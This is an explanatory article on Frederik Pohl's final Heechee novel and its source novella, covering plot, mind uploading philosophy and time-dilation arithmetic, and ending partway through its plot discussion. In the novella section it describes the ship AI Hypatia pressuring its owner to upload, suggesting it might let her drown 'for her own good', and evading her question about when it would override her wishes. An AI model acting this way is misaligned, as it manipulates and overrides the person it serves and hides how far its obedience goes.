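# Frederik Pohl's The Boy Who Would Live Forever (2004), the last Heechee novel

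## The book, its characters and how it was assembled

*The Boy Who Would Live Forever: A Novel of Gateway* is a science fiction novel by the American writer and editor Frederik Pohl. Tor published it in October 2004, when Pohl was 84. It is the sixth and last book of his Heechee series, about an alien species whose abandoned ships and tools humans find and learn to use. The series began with *Gateway* (1977), which the *SF Encyclopedia* entry *Pohl, Frederik* describes as almost certainly his best novel. The previous book in the series, *The Gateway Trip* (1990), was a collection of linked pieces.

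Readers need only a little background from the earlier books to follow the plot. Gateway is an asteroid where humans find hundreds of working Heechee ships. Each ship flies a preset course to an unknown destination. The prospectors who ride them may come back with an artifact worth a fortune, with nothing, or dead. Robinette Broadhead, the hero of the first novel, buys his passage to Gateway with a lottery win. According to Wilcox's *The Heechee Series by Frederik Pohl* (2019), he runs into a black hole on his third trip, escapes, and collects a huge bonus. His lover, Gelle-Klara Moynlin, remains trapped. Time runs slower near a black hole (an effect called time dilation), and in Pohl's *Hatching the Phoenix* thirty or forty years pass outside while Klara experiences a moment. In the third novel, a young man named Wan accidentally frees her while looking for his father. Broadhead dies in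 that book and lives on in machine storage, as a computer copy of his memories and personality. He stays offstage in the 2004 novel, as Jerry Wright notes in his *Book Review* for the magazine *Bewildering Stories*.

The Heechee are still alive in the Core, a region inside a black hole at the galaxy's centre, where time runs about forty thousand times slower than outside. They hid there because they feared the Foe, beings of pure energy that they believed were wiping out organic intelligence wherever they met it.

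### Three stories and some new chapters

*The Boy Who Would Live Forever* is a fix-up, a novel assembled from earlier stories with new material to join them. Tor's copyright page credits three earlier works, according to a transcription on the bibliography site Author Wars.

The first of the three earlier stories used in the novel is a novella of the same title, which Robert Silverberg included in his 1999 anthology *Far Horizons*. Pohl turned it into two parts of the book, "From Istanbul to the Stars" and "In the Steps of Heroes". Steven Silver, reviewing *Far Horizons* for *BookPage*, singled out the novella's portrayal of boredom aboard a starship and its creatures of almost godlike power. The second is "Hatching the Phoenix", Klara's story, which ran in two instalments in *Amazing Stories*, in Fall 1999 and Winter 2000. Before the novel came out, it was nominated for best novella in the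 2000 Locus Poll, according to Author Wars, and appeared in two anthologies, according to Worlds Without End. The third, "A Home for the Old Ones", is a short story that Telltale Books dates to May 2002, in an anthology for the thirtieth anniversary of the publisher DAW. The Old Ones are australopithecines, early relatives of humans, whom the Heechee took from Earth.

That leaves three characters without a credit: the Heechee named Achiever, the preacher Orbis McClune, and Marc Antony, a machine mind (an artificial intelligence that was never a living person). Their chapters were probably new in 2004, but the credits can't fully confirm this. Tor says the older portions appeared "in different form", so any of the three might have had a small part in one of them.

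### A birthday in Istanbul

Pohl begins *The Boy Who Would Live Forever* in a kitchen, where Stan Avery, half American and very poor, is cutting up vegetables for his seventeenth birthday dinner. His father, Walter, is out getting saffron and mussels. Then the "Wrath of God" comes. This is the popular name for an unexplained fit of disorientation that seizes every human being in the solar system at once, every six weeks or so. Stan drops the knife so as not to cut himself, finds a chair and waits. To him it feels like a "vast, lonely, erotic nightmare", not very different from yearnings he already has, and he doesn't much mind it.

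When the Wrath passes, Stan turns on the news. There are fires and car crashes all over the city, and an oil tanker with nobody fit to steer it has hit a cruise-ship dock and exploded. Stan yawns and goes back to his chores. He puts on some jazz and wonders whether his father has stayed sober long enough to buy him a present. Then two police officers come to the door and ask if this is where Walter Avery "lived", and Stan realises from the past tense that his father is dead. Walter, who witnesses said was drunk, had fallen while crossing a street, and a taxi driver affected by the Wrath ran over him.

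Stan's father, Walter, translated for the American consulate at Turkish wages and had already drawn more salary than he had earned. The landlord, Mr. Ozden, calls to offer his sympathies, mentions three weeks' rent, and suggests that Stan work in the brothel that Ozden's cousin runs on the premises. Instead, while Ozden is at prayer, Stan's friend Tan Kusmeroglu arrives in his boss's van, and within ten minutes they move the drums, the trumpet and the records out of the flat. Tan also talks Stan out of going to the morgue, because whoever identifies the body will have to pay for a funeral, and Stan never collects it. He becomes an unregistered nonperson in a city of 25 million and sleeps in Tan's room. Tan's father suggests that he try guiding tourists.

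Until that day he had dreamed of becoming a Gateway prospector, and he cries when he sees that he will never have the fare. The chapter makes it easy to see why someone would climb into a ship without knowing where it goes. In "Hatching the Phoenix", Klara also remembers being poor. She drove tourists around Venus as a girl, and all she wanted was enough money for full medical cover and a home that didn't stink of old seafood.

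Nobody in Istanbul ever suspects that a boy on a distant Heechee artifact causes the fits, but Pohl had explained them in 1980, in the second Heechee novel. The boy, Wan, was born out there to a prospector who was pregnant when she arrived. In that book's opening chapter, which Macmillan offers as an excerpt, he is fifteen and has had no living company since his parents disappeared when he was four. He travels between two artifacts. One houses the Dead Men, lost prospectors whom machines have stored badly, and Wan pesters his favourite among them to talk about sex. The other has a couch where he can close his eyes and feel that he belongs to a million families. He doesn't know that the couch, which Wilcox describes as a two-way telepathic device, also forces his dreams on the people of Earth.

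The loneliness and lust that Stan feels at the kitchen table therefore come from Wan, another boy who is probably slightly younger. Wan orphans Stan without having heard of him, and years later becomes the villain of Stan's story.

The dates broadly allow this. Stan's birthday falls while prospectors are still flying blind, and Wan was using the couch in those same years. The fits also reach ships in space in both books. In Pohl's *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon*, a crew far beyond Pluto has lost its big telescope during one. But the intervals differ. Paul Hall, who narrates that voyage, puts the cycle at 130 days, give or take a dozen, which is about three times Stan's six weeks. Wan's routine, a few weeks' flight each way with a few days at either end, takes perhaps two months and matches neither. The most likely explanation is that Pohl, writing some twenty years later, didn't look up the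 number.

According to Wright, Stan's father had life insurance that pays just enough for Stan and a friend to reach Gateway. On the asteroid Stan meets Estrella Pancorbo, another young prospector, whose face is disfigured, according to Bookreporter's review. They find nothing on their voyage and return to learn that people have worked out how to steer Heechee ships, so there are no more blind flights and no more fortunes for surviving one. Their one remaining option, according to the Kirkus review, is a mission to the Core. They go, and settle among the Heechee on a world called Forested Planet of Warm Old Star Twenty-Four.

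### Wan, and the people around him

Wan Enrique Santos-Smith is now grown up, immensely rich and, in Kirkus's word, insane. He hates the Heechee and wants to destroy them where they live. One possible grievance comes from the third novel, in which the Heechee tracked him down and captured his ship. Publishers Weekly's review describes a wider motive, saying that he has kept all his childish anger and means to punish every adult who ever frustrated him. That sounds right for the boy in the 1980 novel, who spat at the Dead Men's panels when they bored him and switched them off in mid-sentence. According to the publisher's description on Tor Publishing Group's page for the book, he is a much greater threat than the Foe, and his plan endangers every living being in the galaxy. Making one spoiled human the destroyer is quite a change for a series that had spent two novels on dread of the Foe.

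Two of the apparently new characters are in the book largely because of Wan. The Reverend Orbis McClune, like Wan, hates the Heechee. McClune has died and Wan has bought his stored mind, so he has to decide whether to help Wan, who is plainly mad. Marc Antony is the greatest chef in the galaxy, with thousands of living and stored clients. He is also an undercover agent who travels to keep watch on Wan and the Foe.

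Achiever is a Heechee who leaves the Core to find out what the Foe are doing inside their Kugelblitz, the black hole made of energy instead of matter where they live. Wright says that being forced to associate with humans damages Achiever mentally. He ends up as the troubled friend of Stan and Estrella, which connects his story to theirs.

### Klara and the Crabbers

Klara's storyline has its own plot, with no villain in the magazine version, "Hatching the Phoenix". The details here come from that version, and Pohl may have changed some of them for the novel.

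In 1054 Chinese astronomers saw the explosion of the star that became the Crab Nebula. By Pohl's figures, the light had taken about five thousand years to reach them. A Heechee ship flies faster than light, so it can overtake the light that left the star before the explosion, stop, and look back. Klara has paid for an expedition to do this because the star had a planet with life on it. The observing station is six thousand light-years from the star, which is about right because the light took five thousand years to reach Earth and about a thousand more have passed since. On her way out, Klara crosses the front of the explosion's light and sees the explosion in reverse, as a glare that shrinks back into an ordinary star.

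No simple telescope could show a planet's surface from that distance, so PhoenixCorp, a non-profit started with Klara's money, uses a black hole as a lens. Its gravity bends the planet's light to a point on the far side, where robots are building a dish five hundred kilometres across. The dish reflects the light to a ship at its focus, so the crew face away from the planet to observe it. June Terple, the chief engineer, spent two years finding a black hole in the right position. A neutron star would have given her nearly eighty years of observation, but it has far less mass and would have magnified far less. She had planned to listen for radio signals for almost thirty days, but the planet sends none. Fitting the dish with mirror plates for ordinary light takes more than three weeks, and Klara arrives with four or five days of observation left.

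The Heechee had surveyed this planet half a million years before and recorded six-limbed hunters that threw sharp stones. The crew call them Crabbers and hope they went on to become a civilisation. The first images delight everyone by showing city lights on the night side. As the robots add plates to the mirror, the images sharpen and show that the cities are small and few. Some glow in the infrared, in neat triangles and rectangles as hot as three hundred degrees. Bill Tartch, a broadcaster and Klara's current lover, suggests they are holiday decorations. A formation of airships appears over an ocean, and later two of them are falling in flames with small aircraft flying around them. The glowing rectangles are cities that bombers have burned down. With the finished mirror the crew can make out individual Crabbers, many of them refugees struggling along the roads, and Klara sees an archipelago,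 rather like the island where she lives, on which all the plants are dying.

The episode works as a mystery solved through magnification, and each sharper picture rules out someone's kinder guess about the Crabbers. Klara had pitied them for what their sun was about to do. After seeing the airships, she can't call it all that unjust. Hypatia, the machine mind who runs her ship, isn't surprised by any of it and brings up the Crusades and the world wars.

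Terple wants to leave before the star explodes, since the same lens will concentrate its radiation on the station. Klara overrules her. She moves the crew into two ships a few million kilometres away, has the station's machine mind copied aboard her own, and leaves the instruments running. When Terple protests that the blast could destroy the installation, Klara offers to buy her another one. They watch the star collapse, rebound and fill the room with light. Then the mirror turns to plasma and the last camera goes dead. The Crabbers could not have been rescued or warned, because they had been dead for six thousand years.

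Klara goes home to Raiwea, her island off Tahiti, where she houses about 150 children, many of them orphans. She is still in her own body, having told Hypatia again that she isn't ready for machine storage.

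## People copied into machines, and minds that were never human

Pohl uses the verb "vasten" for moving a living person into machine storage, a step Klara keeps putting off. The dead can be stored too, as Broadhead was, and so can aliens. According to Tor's description of the novel, stored humans and stored Heechee live together in the Core, where later generations can still draw on their knowledge.

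The computers in these stories also run minds that never had a body. Some of these minds talk as if they once had one, and a reader can easily mistake them for stored people.

### Hypatia, Hans and Marc Antony

Klara named her ship's computer after Hypatia of Alexandria, a scholar whom a Christian mob killed in 415, because that Hypatia was smart and snotty. The program took the part seriously. As Pohl tells it in "Hatching the Phoenix", she looked up her template and modelled herself on it as closely as she thought Klara would stand, with the robes, the dislike of men and a grudge against Christians. She describes the murder in the first person. She also dates it to the spring of 450, thirty-five years too late, which is the kind of mistake people make about somebody else's death. (The slip is probably Pohl's own, but it suits her.)

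To Klara, Hypatia is "no more than a simulated approximation" of a woman who once lived. Nobody copied the real Hypatia's mind, so the program is based only on history and legend. Klara can have her reprogrammed, has thought about it more than once, and teases her with the idea of becoming Joan of Arc. Hypatia just shudders at the thought of being a Christian, though for a stored human being this would be a death threat.

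Motor's review for Slashdot describes Marc Antony as a gourmet cook with numerous other talents, and Kirkus adds that he spies. His stored clients can presumably eat, since Hypatia's sales pitch is that a stored person can do anything a living one can, only better. Ships' computers already cook in "Hatching the Phoenix". Hans, who runs the observing station, serves the crew shrimp, risotto and figs in cream, and Hypatia is a little touchy about his reputation. But Hans and Hypatia cook for whoever is aboard, and Klara can order Hypatia to shut up. Marc Antony seems more like a citizen than an appliance, because he roams the galaxy with clients and a secret assignment. Like Marc Antony, Sigfrid von Shrink, the psychotherapist program from the first novel, has a profession and no human past, and he returns in the 2004 book, according to Motor.

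Hans is the only mind that anyone copies in the novella. Klara has him copied because Mark Rohrbeck, the programmer who designed him, doesn't want him ruined. Hans keeps aiming the mirror until it burns, and afterwards he is back in his own datastore. Pohl never explains whether two of him were running in between, and nobody aboard wonders. No one in the story duplicates a stored human, and the reviews of the 2004 novel mention no such case, so we can't safely assume that people in this future can duplicate themselves. It's hard to see what would stop them, though, since Hans fits into Hypatia's spare capacity and a vastened Klara would also be a program.

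### Klara says "not yet"

Hypatia has several arguments for vastening and uses whichever suits the moment. When Klara goes to bed, Hypatia tells her that sleep is a waste of time. When an old Heechee recording of the Crabbers' ancestors eating a young animal alive sickens Klara, Hypatia says vastening would free her from the "nasty kill-and-eat business" altogether. Her main argument is that Klara would live for ever, or nearly so, without the worries of having a body.

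Klara half agrees. She finds the idea scary but not unattractive, and she certainly doesn't want to die, but she wants a child first. A couple of her eggs have been frozen at the clinic on Raiwea for years, and the doctors swear they are still good. Strictly speaking, the eggs weaken her case for waiting, because they would keep just as well if Klara were in a computer, and another woman could carry one. By vastening, she would lose the pregnancy and the birth. She seems to care about these, since she talks of doing what female flesh is best at.

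Klara also needs a father for the baby. Bill Tartch, the likeliest candidate, arrives with a pretty assistant he has been sleeping with throughout the trip. Hypatia, who tells Klara this, has already been recommending Rohrbeck, whose genes she admires. Hypatia may have another motive, since a baby would remove Klara's main reason for keeping her body. Rohrbeck goes home with Klara, stays on the island for a little over three months, and leaves. Pohl mentions no pregnancy, so Klara still has her reason for waiting.

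I'm not sure the child is the whole of it, and Klara doesn't seem to be either.

Klara has money and plenty of years ahead of her even without being vastened, and she asks herself why she isn't looking forward to them. An offer of more years doesn't help much with that. Hypatia also can't tell her from experience what she would lose by being vastened, because Hypatia never had a body. When Hypatia remarks that sex is overrated, Klara points out that neither this Hypatia nor the original ever had any.

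Dozing in the bath, Klara thinks that Hypatia would never let her drown, and then that Hypatia might, to get her into storage. She gets out and asks. Hypatia, who monitors her constantly and even analyses what she leaves in the toilet, answers that she doesn't think she could do it, because "as a general rule" she isn't programmed to go against Klara's wishes. She adds that it would be for Klara's own good. Klara wants to know how general the rule is and what would count as an exception, but before she can ask, Hypatia interrupts with new pictures of the Crabbers' airships on fire. Klara never gets her answer, so her right to refuse depends on a rule whose exceptions she doesn't know. Her fear also assumes that a drowned woman can still be put into storage without having agreed to it.

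### The preacher Wan bought

Orbis McClune was already dead when he went into machine storage. Kirkus mentions that someone sold him to Wan, but not who. Publishers Weekly describes the novel's characters as having to choose what to keep and what to give up, now that they can preserve their personalities for ever. Klara has that choice, but it is unclear from the reviews whether McClune ever did.

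Even if McClune did agree to be stored, he hardly agreed to be sold. The two are hard to separate, because a stored person lives on in a computer that somebody owns, and the owner may come to think of the person as property too. But buying McClune doesn't seem to have made him obedient to Wan. He shares Wan's hatred of the Heechee and still hesitates to help him. Klara could have Hypatia's opinions changed if they became a nuisance, and McClune's dilemma only makes sense if Wan can't do the same to him, or hasn't thought of it.

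Motor notes that the novel explores some of the religious implications of storing people, and McClune, a dead preacher, is the obvious character for this. Suppose he taught the usual things about heaven and judgement. He could decide that he is the same man, in which case death hasn't taken him where he told his congregation it would, and he may not find out whether he was right until the machine storing him shuts down. Or he could preserve his doctrine by deciding that the real McClune has gone on to his reward, but then he would have to live with being something else, with a dead man's sermons in his memory and no idea whether he has a soul.

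### A comb in the brain

Pohl had also considered how someone might do this for real. Pohl and Moravec (1993), in *Souls in Silicon*, an article for the magazine *Omni*, take the reader through a "mind transplant" as the patient. Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. (In "Hatching the Phoenix", Rohrbeck names Hans after "some old computer pioneer", and it's tempting to read this as a wave to Pohl's co-author.)

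The patient is nearly ninety and has six months to live. While the patient is drowsy but awake, surgeons open the skull and expose the corpus callosum, the bundle of about half a billion fibres that carries signals between the two halves of the brain. Computer experts then slide a very fine comb into it. The comb has a hundred thousand tines, each with a hundred thousand contacts, for a total of ten billion, or about twenty per fibre. The tines slip between the fibres without damaging them, and the operation takes about eight hours.

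At first the computer attached to the comb only passes the traffic across and monitors it, gradually building a model of the brain's activity. The patient goes home wearing the computer as a helmet, and the children start calling their parent Darth Vader. The helmet immediately gives the wearer perfect recall of such things as a chicken dish once eaten in Paris. When the model is nearly complete, the computer starts adding its own messages, strong enough to drown out the natural ones when necessary. It is now an auxiliary brain, and it takes over the old brain's functions as that brain deteriorates. By the time the brain dies, the mind is already running in the machine.

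The stored patient can then see through cameras, appear to friends on a screen, and live in any invented world. Pohl and Moravec list the Heechee universe as one example. They concede that this eternity lasts only as long as the patient keeps paying the utility bills. McClune is worse off because Wan owns him.

They guessed that all this was 20 to 50 years away, which puts it between 2013 and 2043. The early part of that range has passed without a mind transplant. They acknowledged that the corpus callosum doesn't directly reach some important parts of the brain, such as the brainstem and cerebellum, so the patient might need more connections than one comb provides. Nerve signals are also partly chemical, so nobody can simply solder a wire to a nerve, and no one could say what kind of interface would work instead.

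### "It is you"

The helmet learns its wearer's friends, tastes and worries, and everything the wearer remembers, from a third birthday party to the last quarrel with a spouse. Of the result, Pohl and Moravec write: "It is you." They don't set out a formal argument, but they seem to need three premises:

1. All experience happens in the brain.
2. The machine learns everything that the brain does.
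3. Whatever has your memories and preferences is you.

They support the first by pointing out that the brain has no senses of its own. It knows only what the eyes, ears and skin send it, so a stored mind with cameras and microphones could see and hear too. This is a fair point about the senses, but it doesn't settle whether a computer experiences anything. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) contrasts biological theorists, who think only living things can be conscious, with functionalists, who think the right causal organisation is enough in any material. He leans towards the functionalists, and asks what would happen if someone replaced your neurons one by one with devices that behaved identically. You would go on acting and talking as before. If your consciousness disappeared, it would have to either vanish when one tiny part was swapped or fade gradually, so that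 you lost much of your experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that your consciousness would most likely remain.

The second premise is doubtful even if the comb works perfectly. Someone who taps the line between two offices hears what people in them tell each other and can infer a good deal from it, but can't read their files. Similarly, the computer might be unable to copy a memory that never came up while it was monitoring.

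But suppose the machine does learn everything, and then the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. The patient is healthy, and the helmet holds a complete model of him that could run on its own. Chalmers calls such a pair BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and like Dave's music, so by the third premise both are Dave. They must then be the same person as each other, which is hard to accept because they will soon think different things and one could die without the other. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and still owns Dave's house. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it's unclear why BioDave's death should make him Dave.

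Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, was happy to have two or more "thinking, feeling versions of you", and expected people to swap and merge memories until identity lost its present meaning. The technology may lead there, but that isn't much comfort to a patient who wants to know whether he himself will wake up.

One way out is to hold that Dave survives as his closest continuer, meaning BioDave if he is around and DigiDave if he isn't. But DigiDave's identity then depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to borrow from Derek Parfit, who discussed a case in which the two halves of one brain go into separate bodies. Neither resulting person is identical to the original, but the original survives in both, and for Parfit this kind of survival is what matters. This view preserves most of what a dying patient would want from the third premise, though it doesn't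 settle which Dave owns the house.

The *Omni* procedure can also be defended on the grounds that it's slow. Chalmers imagines replacing one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It's hard to deny that Dave is still there after the first month, or the second, yet after a hundred months none of his original brain is left. If one of these steps kills him, it can be divided into smaller steps, until the loss of a single neuron has to be fatal. One objection is that this is a slippery slope and Dave might die by degrees, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be killing all of us by degrees too. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive the gradual version, especially if consciousness continued without a break.

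He is much less sure about doing it all at once. If doing it over years is safe, doing it over hours or minutes should be too, and it's hard to say where the danger would start. But the gradual stages may be what lets the person survive, as a ship stays the same ship while its crew replace the planks, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Philosophers are split on a similar case, a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent thought it was death.

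Moravec's own earlier procedure fits the gradual argument better than the helmet does. A robot surgeon models the brain layer by layer, lets the patient, who is awake, test each simulated layer by pressing a button, and removes the tissue only when the patient is satisfied. The helmet builds up a second mind alongside the first. If that mind takes over piece by piece as the brain fails, the patient has a good claim to have survived. If a complete model is ready before the brain has lost anything, it looks more like a separate copy, as DigiDave is, that will take over later.

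McClune had no overlap of either kind. He was stored after he died, so no continuous stream of consciousness connects the preacher to the mind that Wan bought. Chalmers would compare reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. But if the brain never wakes and a computer runs a copy of it, he thinks whether the person survives depends on one's view of ordinary, all-at-once uploading, which he would hesitate to undergo himself. Klara, who is alive and can go slowly, has a better prospect of surviving than the preacher did. McClune's complaint about the sale doesn't depend on whether he survived, because if the stored McClune is conscious, Wan has bought a person, even if it isn't the person who died.

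## Two ways to live a very long time

A stored mind has no body to wear out, so it can last as long as somebody keeps the computer running. Stan Avery outlives nearly everyone he knew on Earth while still in his own body by moving to the Core, where time passes so slowly that most of the people he left behind will have died of old age by the end of his first day there.

Storage removes the limit on how many years a person can experience. Living in the Core doesn't add to that number, because clocks, heartbeats and pregnancies all slow down there by the same factor, and nobody inside notices a difference. A woman who would have had another forty years on Earth has another forty years in the Core, while 1.6 million years pass on Earth. The two are easy to confuse because a stored mind and a resident of the Core may both still be around when everybody else has gone.

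### Forty thousand to one

Motor and Wright both give the ratio as 40,000 to 1. So does Julia Ibarruru, an elderly astronomy teacher on Klara's expedition in "Hatching the Phoenix".

| Time in the Core | Time outside |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 11 hours |
| 1 minute | about 28 days |
| 1 hour | about 4.6 years |
| 1 day | about 110 years |
| 1 week | about 770 years |
| 1 year | 40,000 years |

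People, including Pohl's characters, are careless with this ratio. Klara says that a couple of centuries pass outside for every day in the Core, which is nearly double the right figure. Ibarruru quotes the ratio correctly but then says a week is "nearly a thousand years". Bookreporter's review is much further off, equating five minutes in the Core with centuries at home. Five minutes in the Core is about 139 days outside, and two centuries outside is almost two days in the Core. Motor's illustration, in which some characters live through a week or two while others live through a thousand years, is about right, since a thousand years outside is nine days inside.

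According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, tens of thousands of years pass outside the Core during the novel. This is plausible because Estrella becomes a mother, and if she spent her whole pregnancy in the Core, it lasted about 30,000 years by Earth's calendar.

The Heechee have been outlasting others for much longer. They surveyed the Crabbers' planet half a million years before Klara's expedition and hid in the Core some time later, so at most twelve and a half years have passed for them there. A Heechee who saw the Crabbers' ancestors throwing sharp stones could easily still be alive. In Core time, the Crabbers built cities, bombed them and died in the supernova within about twelve years, and they have been dead for eight weeks.

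The ratio is much easier for people who come out of the Core than for people who go in. Starminder, the Heechee member of Klara's expedition, has left a mate and two young children at home while she spends a year or two outside. Klara assumes that they miss her, which surprises Starminder, because they are asleep and she will be back long before they wake. Two years outside is 26 minutes in the Core. She could stay away for 36 years and still be home by the end of an eight-hour night, though she would have aged 36 years.

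Ibarruru can't make the same sort of visit in the other direction. She tells Starminder that if she went for even a few days, nearly everyone she knows would be gone when she got back, then corrects "nearly everyone" to "everyone". At the end of the novella she goes anyway, with Starminder, and June Terple, the chief engineer, goes to a neutron star to wait eighty years for a second look at the supernova. Those eighty years are seventeen and a half hours in the Core, so Ibarruru may still be awake on her first day there when Terple sees the star explode again.

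### Minds that have to wait

Living in a machine speeds life up instead of slowing it down. In Pohl and Moravec's *Omni* article, a stored person does in seconds what takes "meat friends" hours. If that means an hour's thinking in one second, the ratio is 3,600 to 1. Pohl gives no figure in "Hatching the Phoenix", but the machine minds there are clearly waiting for the humans. When Klara asks Hypatia whether to wear the pearls or the cameo, Hypatia pauses for two or three seconds before she answers. At 3,600 to 1, that would give her two or three hours to think. Hans pauses in the same way before he admits that there is a problem with the mirror, and Klara knows that both pauses are fake.

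If the same figure holds for every machine in the novel, a machine mind on Earth gets through 3,600 years of thought in one year. In that same Earth year, a living person in the Core experiences 13 minutes. A stored mind in the Core experiences about 33 days, because the black hole slows it down and its hardware speeds it up. It is still eleven times slower than a living person on Earth.

The widest gap is between a machine mind outside the Core and a living person inside it, where the two ratios multiply to 144 million to 1. For every second of Stan's life in the Core, Hypatia could think for four and a half years outside. To talk with him, she would have to join him there or wait what felt to her like decades for him to finish a sentence.

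The difference in speed matters most to Marc Antony, who cooks for both the living and the stored. The stored can keep up with him, but an hour-long dinner with a living client lasts five months for him. The reviews don't describe how he fills the time, though it may help explain how a chef with thousands of clients can also work as an undercover agent. He could follow Wan's movements while a client eats. One complaint in the LibraryThing reviews is that Pohl's artificial intelligences often seem to have more personality and depth than his living characters.

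Thinking faster has drawbacks even when nobody is in a black hole. Pohl and Moravec's patient goes back to work after the transplant and finds living colleagues "a little slow and dull". Hypatia tells Klara, who has just made much the same complaint, that meat people are generally boring. The patient also begins to outlive people. Just before his hundredth birthday, he sees through his video eyes that his boss is showing her age, and wishes he had persuaded her to join him. Then he turns down her offer of more work and starts training for a mission to Pluto.

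Storage can also mean losing everyone, but at the pace of ordinary ageing, whereas a newcomer to the Core loses a whole generation overnight. The people left behind can be stored too if they're willing and can afford it, as the patient's wife can be when she dies.

### Klara's volunteers

For some people that is the attraction. Klara runs a programme that sends humans to live among the Heechee as "Citizen Ambassadors", and by the time of "Hatching the Phoenix" she has paid the fares of at least two or three hundred. She assumes their lives were a shambles, since otherwise they wouldn't leave everyone they knew for good. She thinks moving to the Core is better than suicide, then decides it is really "a kind of reverse suicide", because the volunteers stay alive while all the people who made them miserable die.

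Rebecca Shapiro, a dramatic soprano whose larynx was crushed in a plane crash, was one of the first volunteers to go to the Core. Surgeons repaired her larynx well enough for most purposes, but she would never again sing the Queen of the Night. In the Core she stayed with Starminder's in-laws and sang Mozart to the Heechee, which Starminder says she almost came to enjoy. Klara has trouble remembering Rebecca, because what was probably earlier the same day for Starminder must have been years ago for her. Even if the programme had been running for forty years, all the volunteers would have reached the Core within nine hours of one another, and the Heechee would have had to house several hundred unhappy humans in a single day.

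Reverse suicide is a good way to escape a vindictive husband or a creditor. It does little for Rebecca, whom Starminder remembers as very sad, because her throat is still damaged in the Core. At most, she gains an audience that never heard her at her best. It would be a disaster for Mark Rohrbeck, the programmer whose wife has left him. He looks like the sort of person Klara recruits, but he is hurt most by his wife keeping the children, and after a day in the Core he would have lost them completely.

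Ibarruru doesn't fit Klara's theory. Nothing in the novella suggests that her life is in ruins, although she spends it teaching astronomy to students who will never practice it. She wants to see the Core before she dies. She is frightened of losing everyone she knows but decides that the trip is worth it. If she has ten years left to live, she will still have only ten years in the Core, while 400,000 pass on Earth.

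Klara has already been in a black hole. Hers was much more extreme than the Core, where the thirty or forty years she missed would have taken her six and a half to nine hours. She wishes her volunteers well, but says that being in a black hole "hadn't done a thing for me". By then her life already contained plenty of people she could do without. Her trouble seems to be that she can't work out what she wants, and the black hole didn't change that.

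Even so, the Core tempts her. It is the one place in the universe she still wants to see, and while Starminder talks about it, Klara wonders whether it would matter if she spent a week there, or a month, or a year. She would miss the children on her island, but someone would look after them. She doesn't seem to have worked out how much time would pass outside. After a week in the Core, the children would all have been dead for centuries. After a year, 40,000 years would have passed, and she couldn't count on the island or her money still being there.

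### Stan and Estrella at home

Stan has less to lose than Rohrbeck. In the opening chapter he has only the sketchiest memories of family life. Tan's family, the Kusmeroglus, sew him clothes so that he can pass for an American student while he guides tourists, and in the evenings they all argue over what to watch on an old television. In some ways, he likes being part of a real family best. But he is still a guest, and Pohl makes clear that the family's tolerance has limits.

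Stan and Estrella go to the Core because prospecting is finished, not to escape anyone, and they start a family there. Bookreporter's reviewer finds the life they choose disarmingly "ordinary". Publishers Weekly says the couple explore their relationship tentatively and convincingly in a black hole where humans and Heechee are learning to live together.

The time gap can't spoil this for them as long as they stay in the Core, because time passes at the same rate for everyone they need. Klara's volunteers mostly travel away from people, but Stan takes the person he cares about with him, and the child will grow up at the same speed as its parents. They lose only people outside the Core. Tan's sister Naslan was sixteen when Stan moved in, and unless somebody paid to have her stored, she would have grown old and died before he had finished his first day or so in the Core.

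Their slowness also makes them vulnerable. If Wan spends ten years preparing an attack from outside, the people he means to kill have a little over two hours to notice.

### The boy in the title

The boy of the title is almost certainly Stan. Pohl first used the title in 1999, for Stan's story in *Far Horizons*, and he seems to have planned a different one for the novel. "A Home for the Old Ones" is credited on the copyright page of Wollheim's *DAW 30th Anniv Science Fiction* (2002) as an excerpt from a forthcoming book named *From Gateway to the Core*. Using Stan's title for the whole novel applies it to Klara and McClune too, for whom living for ever is a question about machines. It also suits Wan, who is rich enough to live as long as he likes and has never grown up.

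For Stan, "forever" most likely means outlasting everyone. He settles in the Core in the flesh, and neither the publisher nor the reviewers mention anyone vastening him. If he lives there for another sixty years by his own count, 2.4 million years will pass on Earth, several times as long as our species has existed so far. A stored mind outside the Core, running at Pohl and Moravec's speed, would get through sixty years of experience in six days.

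Stan may later live on in the other way, as a stored mind. The Core has stored humans and Heechee too, and he could presumably join them when he is old. Bookreporter's reviewer seems to mean something like this when she says that he and Estrella "could well end up living forever".

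## How the book ends the series, and what reviewers said

Stan and Estrella can grow old in the Core only if nobody destroys it. For most of the series the Foe were the most likely to destroy it, but Pohl had already resolved that threat in the fourth novel, *The Annals of the Heechee* (1987).

### A truce with the Foe

According to Wilcox, the Heechee believed the Foe were adding mass to the universe so that it would collapse sooner. They thought the Foe wanted to change the conditions just after the Big Bang that would presumably follow, so that the new universe would suit life made of energy and produce less organic life.

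When Broadhead, by then a stored mind, and the Heechee finally meet the Foe, the Foe turn out to be less fierce than the Heechee feared. The Foe learn that some humans choose machine storage before their bodies wear out, because life is better in the computer. This persuades the Foe to let humans and Heechee go on evolving while they themselves continue adding mass.

The book ends in an odd sort of peace. The Foe probably tolerate organic life because they have noticed that it is turning into something like themselves without any help, not because they have decided it is worth having. Klara, who keeps telling Hypatia that she isn't ready for that change, owes her safety partly to people who were. The universe is still going to collapse. If that is ten billion years away, it is only 250,000 years away for the Heechee, because time runs forty thousand times slower in the Core, the black hole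 where they hide.

In the last book, the Foe have agreed to leave everyone alone, but the Heechee don't quite trust them, which is presumably why Achiever goes to look at the Kugelblitz. Their distrust is understandable, since by the Core's calendar they fled so recently that any adult would remember it. Tor's description also leaves open the possibility that the Foe will attack. Some accounts of the novel overlook the truce. Motor calls the Foe "hell-bent on eliminating organic intelligences", and the reference entry *Pohl, Frederik 1919–* describes the plot as an effort to save the Heechee from them, without mentioning Wan.

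### Wan's weapon

Wan wants a weapon that can destroy a star, to use against the Heechee. According to Tor's description, everyone else in the galaxy would die as a side effect. Wan also wants the Old Ones he grew up with, whom he regards as his. Motor reports that Pohl makes a few jokes about their personal hygiene.

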